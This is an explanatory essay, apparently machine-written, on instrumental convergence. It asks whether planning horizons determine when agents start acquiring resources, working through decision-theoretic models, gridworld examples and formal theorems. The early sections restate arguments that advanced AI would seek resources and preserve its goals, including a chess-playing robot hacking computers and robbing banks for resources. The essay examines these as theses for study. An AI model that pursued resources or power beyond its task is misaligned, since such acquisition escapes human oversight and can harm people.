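# Why agents with finite planning horizons acquire resources early, and when they start

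## The claim, and what is meant by a planning horizon

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will take some of the same steps to reach them. Acquiring resources is the standard example, since energy, tools, money and computing power are useful for almost any goal. A narrower question is whether a capable agent gathers resources before it needs them, and whether how far ahead it plans determines when it starts. Work on this question comes from the philosophy of artificial intelligence, decision theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn to act from rewards.

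A small example contains most of the problem. In a gridworld, a simulated world of cells through which an agent moves one step at a time, the agent starts at the west end of a corridor. Its target cell is thirteen steps to the east, just behind a door. A key lies in an alcove beside the starting cell, and fetching it takes two steps. The agent cannot see from the start whether the door is locked; it knows only that one door in four is. If it leaves without the key and finds the door locked, it has to walk back twelve cells, fetch the key and walk the twelve cells again, which adds 26 steps. Leaving without the key therefore adds 6.5 steps on average, while fetching it first always adds two. An agent built to arrive soon will therefore fetch the key first, even though it won't use it on three trips out of four.

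Reaching the target cell is the agent's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Getting the key is an instrumental goal, which it pursues only because the key helps it achieve another goal. The key is also a resource, meaning anything that gives the agent more actions to choose from later, because having the key lets the agent walk through a locked door.

### Why almost any goal calls for resources

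The modern argument starts with Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Every computation and physical action uses up space, time, matter and free energy. A system with more of these resources can do better at almost any goal, so a system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal will tend to acquire more of them.

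*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The argument does not depend on how engineers build the robot, whether from neural nets or theorem provers, because it assumes only that the robot chooses actions for their effect on its goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) later adds that the robot would benefit from more computing power for its search algorithms and from money for chess books and tutors. Unless its goals forbid it, the robot could get these by breaking into computers and robbing banks.

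An agent does not have to value resources for their own sake to acquire them. GreaterWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, a reference article on the thesis, compares this to people on an aeroplane. Nearly all of them bought tickets, but it would be a mistake to infer that they enjoy buying tickets, since they did it to get somewhere.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its usual wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) holds that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them raises the chance of success across many final goals and many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The claim covers many goals and situations but not all, so it allows for goals that resources do not serve and situations in which gathering resources is a waste. Bostrom adds that the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it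 is to recognise an instrumental reason.

His case for resources in particular rests on two observations about advanced technology. First, mature technology can turn basic matter and energy to nearly any use, including backup systems, defences and faster computation. Second, it makes resources easy to acquire, since a single self-reproducing space probe, once built and launched, could go on collecting them with little further effort from the agent. Even modest goals could then give an agent reason to acquire resources without limit. An agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to check the count, and then to check the check, as long as this sacrificed nothing else it values.

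That proviso matters a great deal. Bostrom says that agents without easy ways to acquire resources, or without the technology to turn raw material into something useful, may often find that getting more isn't worth the investment. An agent that starts late, after competitors have taken what is accessible, may have nothing left to acquire. Most existing agents ordinarily face these conditions. In the corridor, placing the key five cells deep in its alcove is enough to change what the agent does. Fetching the key then takes ten steps, while going without it adds 8.5 on average, so the same agent, with the same goal and beliefs, leaves the key where it is.

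The GreaterWrong article argues that to show resource acquisition is a convergent strategy, one must show that it beats the best alternative that involves no acquisition, not just that it beats doing nothing. For example, a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco is more useful for getting there than no ticket, but a $400 ticket is more useful still. According to the article, a strategy as general as "get more resources" probably beats its alternatives in most cases, while a narrow one such as "mine them with pickaxes" is much less likely to. The article also names an exception. An agent that is penalized for its impact on the world, and that can satisfy its goals with bounded effort in a bounded region, should take only the minimum.

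Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. He supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random and uses decision theory to ask which choices it would then tend to make. He finds biases towards choices that leave less up to chance and towards preserving the agent's own desires, among others, but he would not give better than even odds that the agent would seek resources. How far this damages the thesis depends on whether the model includes choices made solely to improve the agent's position for later choices, which a model of a one-off choice between outcomes leaves out.

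### Three claims in one

The idea that farsighted agents stock up early combines three claims, and each can fail without the others.

- Capable agents with many different goals acquire resources.
- They do so before they need the resources, and while they are still uncertain whether they ever will.
- The planning horizon sets the onset of acquisition, the first step at which an agent acts to obtain a resource it does not yet need.

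An agent could acquire resources only when it needs them, going back for the key each time it meets a locked door. This behavior would support the claim that agents acquire resources but refute the claim that they do so before they need them. Agents might also all take the key early for a reason unrelated to foresight, such as a habit of picking up keys that earlier rewards had trained. They would then acquire resources before needing them, but the length of their planning horizon would not explain why.

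Omohundro and Bostrom argue mostly that agents acquire resources, and say less about when. Omohundro addresses timing most directly in his 2013 piece, where he says that systems will prefer to acquire resources sooner because they can then use them for longer and because the first to arrive can keep others out. Both reasons are sound where they apply, but neither applies to the corridor. The key is useless until the agent reaches the door, so holding it longer brings no extra use, and no rival is competing for it. In such cases, the reason to acquire a resource before it is needed has to be the loss the agent would suffer if caught without it.

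The two founding texts offer hints about the planning horizon. Bostrom's argument that agents will try to preserve themselves starts from a goal that "extends some way into the future", and in a note on technology he allows that a very high discount rate could discourage an agent from investing in it. Neither text works out how far ahead an agent must look before it starts collecting resources, which requires a model that includes time.

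### Markov decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward, a number the agent receives for taking an action in a state. Most versions add a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so anything from the past that still matters must be part of the state.

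In the corridor, a state records which cell the agent occupies, whether it holds the key, and what it has found out about the door. The actions are moves. Most moves have only one possible result, but when the agent arrives at the door, there is a probability of one quarter that it enters a state in which the door is locked. Otherwise it enters one in which the door is open. Modelling the lock as a draw made on arrival represents the agent's ignorance without a more complicated model. The reward is 1 for reaching the target cell and 0 for everything else, including getting the key.

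A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The value of a state under a policy is the reward that the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \,\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now. An optimal policy makes this value as large as possible. If the optimal policy fetches the key, then the instrumental goal has come out of the calculation, since nobody put it into the reward. Later work proves a theorem about resources in roughly these terms.

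### Five things called a horizon

Researchers use the word "horizon" for at least five quantities, and an agent can be long on one and short on another.

The simplest meaning of "planning horizon" is lookahead, the number of future steps H whose outcomes the agent predicts and weighs when it chooses an action. *Planning Horizon*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, classifies agents by their lookahead. A finite-horizon planner looks a fixed number of stages ahead, and one that looks only one step ahead is called greedy, or myopic. An indefinite-horizon planner looks ahead to an end point without knowing beforehand how many steps away it is, and an infinite-horizon planner plans on going on forever. Many practical planners are receding-horizon agents, which plan H steps ahead, take one step, and then plan H steps ahead again.

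If we ignore discounting, an agent in the corridor gives full weight to rewards within its lookahead and none to rewards beyond it. An agent that looks five steps ahead sees no reward, so it has no reason to fetch the key. An agent that looks fourteen steps ahead can see the target only by the direct route. The plan that includes the key takes fifteen steps and appears to earn nothing, so the agent sets off without the key. If the door proves locked, it is stuck, because going back for the key and returning takes 27 steps and no plan of fourteen steps reaches the target. An agent that looks twenty steps ahead fetches the key at once. The exact relation between lookahead, distance and lead time (the number of steps needed to obtain a resource) gives a set of formulas for when acquisition starts.

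How far ahead an agent must plan to act optimally depends on the task. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines the effective planning window of a decision process as the smallest number of steps W for which planning W steps ahead always gives an optimal policy. It also bounds the number of samples a learner needs by $T^2A^W$, where T is the length of the episode and A is the number of actions. Designers keep lookahead short because this bound grows exponentially with W. With four possible moves per step, fifteen steps allow more than a billion different sequences.

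The number H measures an agent's foresight only when the agent has no estimate of the reward beyond those H steps. A planner may look only a few steps ahead and add a learned estimate of the reward that will follow. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a planner that avoids myopic plans by adding the discounted rewards of the next few steps to an estimate of long-term value near the end of the plan. In a navigation task, a version with a five-step horizon did much better than one with a single-step horizon, and lengthening the horizon to nine steps did not change the final performance. An agent like this could fetch the key with a lookahead of two if it had learned that states in which it has a key are worth more.

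Discounting gives a different kind of horizon, with no fixed end. The weights on successive rewards, 1, γ, γ² and so on, add up to 1/(1−γ). Researchers commonly take this sum as the effective length of the horizon, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. This is only a rule of thumb, because with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away still has 35 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, and later rewards also count.

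In the corridor, an agent with γ = 0.9 values fetching the key first at 0.9 to the fifteenth power, or 0.206, and going directly at 0.195, after allowing for the chance of the long walk back. It therefore takes the key, even though both the door and the target lie beyond its effective horizon of ten steps. With γ = 0.8 the values are 0.035 and 0.041, so it leaves the key. Moving the door a hundred cells away would change neither decision, because the longer walk delays the reward on both plans and so nearly cancels out of the comparison. After the same change, an agent with a fixed lookahead of twenty steps would no longer take the target into account.

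Bostrom relies on the same cancellation in a note on cosmic expansion. Exponential discounting does not by itself give an agent a reason to eventually stop sending out probes. The resources that later probes bring back are worth almost nothing today, but the resources used to send them are equally far off and are discounted by the same factor, apart from a constant. Discounting affects the decision through the delay between using resources to send a probe and benefiting from what it brings back.

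A long delay of that kind can still change behaviour sharply. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that values information with one that plans for reward alone, in tasks where an agent can spend steps observing before it commits. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the two behaved identically, making about two observations on one task and about six on another. At γ = 0.99, the agent that valued information succeeded more often, by 22 percentage points on the first task and 7 on the second. Information is a kind of resource, and the benefit of gathering it appeared only when the discount factor was high enough for the value of several successive observations to count. The change occurred between γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, which correspond to effective horizons of 20 and 100 steps.

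A third meaning of "horizon" is the length of the episode, the number of steps before the task ends and resets. Textbooks call such a task a "finite-horizon" problem, however far ahead the agent plans. An episode may run for hundreds of steps while the agent plans only ten ahead. Episode length limits how much a resource can be worth, since a key is useless if the episode ends before the agent can use it. It does not determine whether the agent recognizes what the resource is worth.

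For trained systems, another time span matters, which is the period over which training credits an action for its later results. A system with no explicit lookahead may still pick up keys, because doing so came before a reward in training and the training procedure reinforced it. The GreaterWrong article allows for this when it describes a system that gains computing power, does better, and then repeats whatever behaviour led to the gain. An observer might be unable to tell such a system from one that plans.

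Finally, evaluators of AI systems use "time horizon" to mean the length of task that a system can complete with some stated reliability, usually measured by how long a skilled person would need. This measures what a system can accomplish rather than how far ahead it plans. A system might complete a long task through short-sighted steps if each result makes the next step obvious, and a system that plans far ahead might fail at a short task because it lacks skill. Whether systems with long task horizons also tend to acquire resources early is an empirical question.

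### How accuracy limits a useful horizon

Looking further ahead can reveal more uses for resources, and it is more or less always an advantage when the agent's model of the world is correct and computation is unlimited. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* examines which features of the rewards and transitions limit the loss from a short horizon in this case. Most agents, however, have to estimate their model from experience, and then a longer horizon can make their plans worse.

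The main result comes from *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015). The paper distinguishes the evaluation horizon, which is part of the problem and determines how a policy is scored, from the planning horizon, which the agent's designer can choose. Both are discount factors. The agent estimates a model from data, computes the policy that would be best if the model were true, and follows that policy. The planning loss is how much worse this policy does in the real environment than the best possible one.

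Their explanation is overfitting, which means fitting a theory to accidents in a small sample. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so, barring ties, only one policy can be optimal, whatever the agent believes about how actions change the world. As γ rises, more policies become optimal under some possible set of transitions. With |S| states and |A| actions there are $|A|^{|S|}$ policies, and for γ close enough to 1 at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ of them can be optimal. For ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 out of 1,024. The more policies can be optimal, the more easily errors in the data can lead the agent to choose a bad one.

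They then prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the planning loss is no greater than

$$\frac{\gamma_{eval}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{eval})(1-\gamma)}R_{max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{R,\gamma}|}{\delta}}$$

Here $R_{max}$ is the largest possible reward, n is the number of samples for each pair of state and action, and $|\Pi_{R,\gamma}|$ is the number of candidate policies. The left term accounts for the loss from shortsightedness, and it falls to zero as γ approaches the evaluation value. The right term accounts for the loss from a faulty model, and it grows with γ and shrinks as n increases. The sum is therefore usually smallest at some intermediate γ, which increases with n.

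The bound is numerically very loose. For ten states, two actions, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the model-error term exceeds the largest total reward any policy could earn until the agent has roughly 250,000 samples of every state-action pair. The theorem gives a reason to expect the pattern, but the experiments have to show that it occurs with realistic amounts of data.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision processes of that size, with an evaluation discount factor of 0.99, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short runs of experience. In a typical process, the loss fell as the planning discount factor rose from zero, reached a minimum well short of 0.99, and then climbed again. With more data the minimum moved towards longer horizons, and this held in almost all of the individual processes as well as on average. They found the same pattern when they limited lookahead directly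 in RockSample, a benchmark task whose episodes usually last hundreds of steps. There they varied how deep a search algorithm could look and how many simulated runs it could use. The algorithm always earned the most at an intermediate depth, and the best depth increased as the number of runs went from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also finds that intermediate discount factors do best and that the best value rises as the model improves. *POMRL* (2022) describes the same trade-off for an agent that learns across related tasks. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) instead varies the horizon, so that the agent looks further ahead in regions where its model's accumulated errors are small. Such an agent has no single value of H from which to predict when it will start collecting resources.

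These experiments show which horizon gives an agent the most reward, but they included no resources, so they bear only indirectly on acquisition. An agent whose horizon is too long for its model acts on bad predictions about the distant future, and may gather things it never needs or neglect things it will need. Suppose the agent in the corridor must estimate the chance of a locked door from five earlier doors. There is a 0.24 probability that all five were open, in which case the agent concludes that doors are never locked and walks past the key, however far ahead it can see.

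Precautionary acquisition tends to be most attractive in the conditions where long-range planning is least reliable. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2024) finds support for the idea that shorter horizons can help, especially when the agent cannot observe its full environment. For example, an agent that cannot observe whether a door is locked has the most to gain from holding a key, provided it has seen enough doors to know roughly how often they are locked.

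## Why take a resource that may never be used

An agent can have good reason to take a resource that it will probably never use. Let p be the probability that the need arises, v the amount by which the agent then does better with the resource than without it, and c the cost of getting it. The basic test is to acquire the resource when

$$pv > c$$

Suppose taking a key lowers an agent's reward by 2, and there is a 0.4 probability that the agent will need the key to open a door that adds 10. Taking the key then raises the agent's expected reward by 2 (0.4 × 10 − 2). The agent ends up 2 worse off the six times in ten that it never uses the key, and 8 better off the other four times. With these rewards, the key is worth taking whenever the probability of needing it is above 0.2. This assumes that the agent plans far enough ahead to take the door into account, and it ignores discounting.

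The value v is the difference between the outcomes with and without the key, so it shrinks if the agent has another way in. If the agent could climb through a window at a cost of 3, the key would save it only 3. That saving is worth 1.2 on average, which is less than the key costs.

The test doesn't require a cautious agent. In the previous section's corridor, the key works like insurance, because a trip with it always takes 15 steps, while a trip without it takes either 13 or 39. An agent that dislikes risk would want that key even more than one that cares only about averages. Here the key is more like a gamble, because an agent that takes it either loses 2 or gains 8, while an agent that goes without it is certain to end at zero. A sufficiently risk-averse agent would refuse this key. Early acquisition is therefore poor evidence that an agent is cautious.

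### General and specialised resources

Now suppose the agent will face at most one of four tasks, each with probability 0.1 and worth 10. A tool that serves only one task has an expected value of 1, so it isn't worth a price of 2, but a tool that serves all four has an expected value of 4 and is worth buying at that price.

The specialised tool is worth less than the general one because the probability is spread over four tasks. If only one task were possible, with probability 0.4, both tools would be worth 4. Spreading the same 0.4 evenly over four tasks cuts the specialised tool's value to a quarter and leaves the general tool's value unchanged. General tools often take more to acquire or do each job less well, but the agent in this example could give up as much as 4 for the general tool, or 2 for one that does each job half as well, and still break even on average.

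*Decision Flexibility*, a 2013 paper, makes a similar point, treating flexibility as the ability to do better once missing information arrives. A buyer who expects to drive often on treacherous mountain roads might choose a Jeep over a Cadillac, and an agent gathering resources has to work out which ones will best ensure its survival, given what it can reasonably expect. The OECD uses the term "dedicated" for investments at the other extreme, such as fishing fleets, which have one specific use and which their owners cannot readily convert to another. Money, energy and computing power are the usual examples of general resources, though Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, cautions that treating them as useful for every end takes quite a bit of idealisation.

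The same test limits how much an agent should gather, because it applies separately to each additional unit. Suppose the four tasks are independent, so several can come up, and each tool can serve any task but breaks after one use. The chance that at least one task comes up is 0.344, so the first tool is worth 3.44. The chance that at least two come up is only 0.052, so a second tool is worth about 0.52. At a price of 2, the agent buys only one tool.

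A similar limit appears in *Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals* (2026), which models a household saving for a goal with a fixed deadline, such as university tuition, while keeping a reserve for emergencies. The household can commit its funds to the goal in advance or keep them flexible. In the paper's numerical example, flexibility is worth the most at intermediate wealth, where paying for the goal would badly deplete the reserve. It is worth little to a household too poor to afford the goal, and nothing to one rich enough to pay for both. If this pattern holds more widely, an agent motivated only by precaution has a reason to stop acquiring resources once it has enough for both its goal and emergencies. Bostrom's claim that even modest goals could justify unlimited acquisition depends on the agent finding a further use for the surplus, such as checking its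 paperclips again.

An agent could also keep preparing forever. *P₂B*, an essay on planning, describes resource acquisition as passing the buck, because an agent that cannot reach its goal by any obvious action leaves the job to its future self, which will be better equipped. If every future self did the same, the agent would never reach its goal. The essay argues that a sensible planner takes actions that lead directly to the goal whenever it sees them, and that endless preparation is mostly a danger in toy problems. The expected-value test also counts against endless preparation, since v comes entirely from using the resource. A key that the agent will certainly never use has a p of zero, so it isn't worth any effort to get.

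### The value of waiting

So far the agent could only buy the key now or go without it, but it may also be able to wait and see whether it needs the key. If it can still buy the key for 2 at that point, it pays only in the four cases out of ten where the key is useful. Waiting then yields 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 on average, while buying now yields 2. The expected-value test therefore shows only that buying now is better than never buying, which is not enough to show that an agent will acquire a resource early.

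Early acquisition wins if the key might no longer be available later. Let q be the probability that the agent can still get it for 2 when the need arises. Waiting then yields 3.2q, which is less than 2 only if q is below 0.625. In general, acquiring now is better than waiting when

$$q < \frac{pv-c}{p(v-c)}$$

This threshold depends heavily on how likely the agent is to need the key. If the probability is 0.8, the agent should buy now unless it is at least 94 per cent sure of being able to buy later. If the probability is 0.25, it should buy now only if its chance of being able to buy later is below 25 per cent. So the less likely an agent is to use a resource, the scarcer the resource must be to justify taking it early.

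Often the resource will still be available later but will cost more. If the later price is c′ and the agent would still pay it, buying now is better when c < pc′. In the example, the price would have to rise from 2 to more than 5. The same rule explains why the agent in the corridor fetches a nearby key at the start but leaves one deep in its alcove. In both cases, c′ is the long walk back for the key, which the agent has to make only one time in four.

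A refund makes early acquisition more attractive because it reduces the loss if the resource goes unused. If the agent can sell an unused key for 1, buying now yields 2.6 on average, and the threshold for q rises from 0.625 to about 0.81. With a full refund, buying now is exactly as good as waiting with a guaranteed supply. Specialised equipment tends to resell for little because few others want it.

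Whether agents acquire resources early therefore depends heavily on their surroundings. The value of q is lower when rivals might take the key, or when the need for it arises with little warning, since an agent with three steps to spare can't fetch a key that is five steps away in time. In a world with open shops, steady prices and plenty of notice, a capable agent with long foresight would buy most things only when it needed them.

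### Option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the version that matters here, in response to studies of pollution damage that treated uncertain outcomes as certain. Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older concept that depended on risk aversion and could be negative.

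Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the model in its simplest form. The owner of a tract of land can develop or preserve it in each of two periods, but cannot undo development. The future benefits are uncertain, and the owner learns what they are at the start of the second period. Write B₁ and B₂ for the benefits in the two periods, with 0 for preserved land, 1 for developed land and θ for the unknown facts. Preserving the land in the first period is worth

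$$B_1(0)+\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\,B_2(1,\theta)\}\right]$$

because the owner can choose again after learning θ. Developing it is worth only

$$B_1(1)+\mathbb{E}\left[B_2(1,\theta)\right]$$

because no choice remains. Someone who ignored the chance to learn would simply compare average future benefits, something that Fisher admits he and generations of cost-benefit analysts have done. They would undervalue preservation by

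$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\,B_2(1,\theta)\}\right]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[B_2(0,\theta)],\,\mathbb{E}[B_2(1,\theta)]\}$$

This difference is the option value. It can never be negative, since an owner who learns something useless can always ignore it.

For example, suppose developed land will be worth 6 in the second period, and preserved land will be worth either 10 or nothing, with equal probability. Developing now also brings in an extra 1 in the first period. An owner who compares only averages expects 7 from developing now and 6 from waiting and developing later, and so develops now. But an owner who waits can preserve the land if it turns out to be worth 10 and develop it otherwise, which is worth 8 on average. The option value is the difference between 8 and 6, and this extra 2 makes waiting better than developing now.

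The key has an option value too. Learning whether it will need the key before deciding whether to buy it yields the agent 3.2, while the best choice without that knowledge yields 2. The agent should therefore pay at most 1.2 to find out before deciding.

Fisher compares this model with one by Dixit and Pindyck in which a firm decides when to build a factory. Suppose the factory costs 90 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 10 this year, and from next year it will sell for either 15 or 5, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now yields an average profit of 20. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it has a 50 per cent chance of a profit of 75 next year, which is worth about 34 today. So the firm should wait. Fisher proves that the option value in this model has the same form as the one in the land model.

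Option value is a reason for the landowner to keep the wild land it already has, but a reason for the firm to put off acquiring a factory. In both models, it is a reason to avoid the step that the agent can't take back. Buying a key with no refund is such a step if the shop will still be open tomorrow. If the shop is about to close for good, walking away is the irreversible step, so option value is a reason to buy.

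An agent can use money to buy a key, a ladder or a map, but once it has bought a key, it usually can't exchange the key for one of the others. An agent with uncertain needs therefore has reason to acquire general resources early and convert them into specialised ones late. The exceptions are specialised items that may soon run out, which it should acquire early.

Fisher points out that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker learns something by waiting and is still free to act on it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that this also assumes the information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Sometimes an agent can learn what a resource is good for only by having it. A prospector, for example, may have to buy a drill to find out whether a site contains any minerals. The agent would then learn nothing by waiting, and the value of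 information would favour early acquisition.

### Preference for flexibility

Arrow and Fisher's landowner knows what she wants but not what the land will be worth. People may also want to keep their options open because they are unsure what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between menus, where a person picks a set of options and later picks one item from it.

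Imagine a traveller booking a restaurant for tomorrow. One serves only fish, another serves only meat, and a third serves both. If she knew she would want fish, the third restaurant would be no better for her than the first. Kreps allows for a traveller who strictly prefers the third to either of the others. He assumes that a menu is always at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it, and shows that, under a further consistency condition, such a person chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. The value of a menu A takes the form

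$$U(A)=\sum_{s}\max_{a\in A}u(a,s)$$

where s ranges over the tastes she might turn out to have, and u includes how much weight each one gets. If she is equally likely to want fish or meat, and gets 10 from the dish she wants and 4 from the other, then either of the limited restaurants is worth 7 on average and the one that serves both is worth 10. She would pay up to 3 extra to book it.

A resource enlarges an agent's later menu, so Kreps's result is often a natural explanation of why agents would want resources, especially general ones. But it gives only limited support to the idea that agents acquire resources early. Kreps assumes that a larger menu is never worse, so he does not prove that rational agents like flexibility. In his model the agent also gives up nothing for the larger menu, whereas an agent usually has to give something up to get a resource. And the theorem gives the traveller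 no reason to book a table today if she can still get one tomorrow, since she loses nothing by waiting until she knows what she wants.

Some agents prefer a smaller menu. A person trying to give up drinking may choose a restaurant that serves no alcohol because she expects to be tempted. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's analysis to allow for this. Its richer set of choices also makes the set of possible future preferences essentially unique, which it was not in Kreps's model. An agent of this kind might refuse a free key, or throw one away, to stop its future self from opening the door.

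### Whose uncertainty, and about what

Arguments for early acquisition appeal to uncertainty of several kinds, and they don't all give an agent a reason to do anything.

An agent may be uncertain about the world, for example about whether a door is locked. The expected-value test and Arrow and Fisher's model require only this kind of uncertainty. It can justify taking a resource such as a key in advance, but it can also justify checking the door first. Tarsney shows that free information never leaves an agent with fewer possibilities, because the agent can always act as if it had learned nothing. If checking takes little effort and the key will still be available afterwards, the agent should check first.

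An agent may instead be uncertain about its own future goals, which is easy to confuse with uncertainty about the world. A robot whose only goal is to do whatever its owner asks may not know tomorrow's task, but its goal stays the same, and a general tool helps it achieve that goal. Suppose, by contrast, that an agent wants A, has a 0.4 chance of wanting B by tomorrow, and can buy a tool worth 10 to whichever goal it then has. If it cares about satisfying whatever it will want, as Kreps's traveller does, the tool is worth 10. If it judges only by its present goal, the tool is worth at most 6. If pursuing B with the tool would set A back by 15, the tool is worth nothing by that same standard, since the expected harm of 6 cancels the expected benefit.

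Most arguments for instrumental convergence leave aside the possibility that an agent's goals will change. Tarsney makes the standard assumption that agents are certain their goals will not change, and Omohundro and Bostrom argue that agents will try to keep their goals fixed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, even a rational agent might expect its goals to change, and whether it should stockpile resources for its future self would depend on how much it cares about what that self will want.

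Finally, an observer's uncertainty about an agent's goals gives the agent no reason to acquire resources if the agent itself knows those goals. Suppose there are four possible tasks, each worth 10. A specialised tool that works for one task costs 1, and a general tool that works for all four costs 2. An agent that must buy a tool before being randomly assigned a task should buy the general one, which leaves it with 8. Four agents that each already know their task should buy the specialised tool for it, which leaves each with 9. An observer who doesn't know which agent has which task would also give each task a probability of one quarter, but would be wrong to conclude that the agents will buy general tools.

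Tarsney examines what an observer can predict about an agent when uncertain of its goals. He describes a situation by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that the agent could bring about from it. He assumes that the agent's goals are random, in a way that favours no outcome over another, rules out no range of goals, and excludes agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. Earlier work on reinforcement learning similarly averaged over reward functions. If one option gives the agent every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first option enlarges the set in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least some small risk to get it.

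But real choices rarely offer more of everything. An agent that spends 2 on a key gains what is behind the door but loses whatever else it could have done with the money. Gallow raises a related difficulty about his own model. An early action that leaves more choices open belongs to more of the agent's possible plans, which makes the agent somewhat more likely to take it. But those plans also leave more to chance, which makes the agent somewhat less likely to choose them. Gallow has no idea which effect would be larger in a given case.

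Tarsney goes further and proves that no measure of power can both rank all situations and predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four equally likely outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out, leaving the rest at one third each, or raise one to a half, leaving the rest at one sixth each. An agent that finds only one outcome bad will rule it out, which guarantees a good result. An agent that finds only one outcome good will raise that outcome's probability to one half, because ruling out another would raise it only to one third. An observer who has no idea which sort of agent is more common can't say which option is more likely to be chosen.

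Tarsney thinks predictions based on instrumental convergence become more reliable when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would then do better to take that chance, unless the drawbacks were very large or its prospects were already very good. He expects instrumental convergence to be relatively little help in predicting what agents will do in a world where many of them compete and where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

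## A proof that agents take cheap resources, and what it leaves out

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) contains one of the earliest formal proofs that agents acquire resources, a claim Omohundro and Bostrom had argued for informally. The paper proves that, in its model, an agent with no uncertainty about the future takes resources from parts of the world it doesn't care about whenever those resources let it do better elsewhere.

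### Regions and resources

The model divides the universe into n regions. At each time step, region i is in some state $s_i$, and the agent chooses an action $a_i$ for it. A deterministic transition function $T_i(a_i, s_i)$ then gives the region's next state. An action in one region can affect another region only through the agent's resources.

At step t the agent holds a set of resources $R^t$. It assigns some of them to regions, each resource to at most one region, and keeps the rest in reserve. The resources it assigns to a region, $R_i^t$, determine which actions it can take there. A resource transition function $T_i^R$ gives the resources that come back from the region afterwards, which may be fewer than went in, the same, or more. The agent's holdings at the next step are whatever it kept in reserve plus whatever came back:

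$$R^{t+1} = \Big(R^t - \bigcup_i R_i^t\Big) \;\cup\; \bigcup_i T_i^R(R_i^t, a_i^t, s_i^t)$$

Storing resources in reserve consumes nothing, and the resources never wear out. They don't have to be physical. For example, a technique for refining ore counts as a resource if an agent needs it to turn ore into fuel.

A strategy is a complete list of actions and assignments, ending when the agent halts. It is feasible if the agent always has the resources it calls for. Each region has its own utility function $U_i$, and the agent adds these up over regions, looking only at the final state:

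$$U(s) = \sum_{i} U_i(s_i)$$

The agent follows a feasible strategy that maximizes this sum. Several strategies may tie, so the theorems are about the set of all optimal strategies. The theorems use four definitions.

- The agent is indifferent to region i if $U_i$ has the same value for every state of that region.
- An action in region i is null if it brings back nothing new, so that $T_i^R(R_i, a_i, s_i) \subseteq R_i$.
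- A cheap lunch in region i is a plan for that region in which every action returns at least the resources that went into it, and at least one action also brings back something new.
- A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with.

A cheap lunch is compatible with a strategy if it uses only resources that the strategy holds in reserve or has already assigned to that region.

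Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe cheap lunches as actions that return the resources they use, and give the example of solar panels, which take energy to build and return it later. Their formal definition is narrower, because each action must return what went into it within a single time step. Solar panels meet it only if one time step is long enough to build them and run them until they have returned that energy. The theorems therefore leave out investments that use resources now and return more later, which are the cases where an agent's foresight should matter most.

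### The three theorems

Theorem 1 covers resources that the agent may have no use for. Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, and some optimal strategy is compatible with a cheap lunch there. Then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i. Adding the lunch changes nothing in the other regions, and the agent doesn't care what happens in region i, so its utility stays the same. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy, so the result holds for free lunches whatever the agent wants in the other regions.

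Theorem 1 shows only that taking the resources is no worse than leaving them, and the two may be equally good. An observer therefore can't rule out that the agent will take them.

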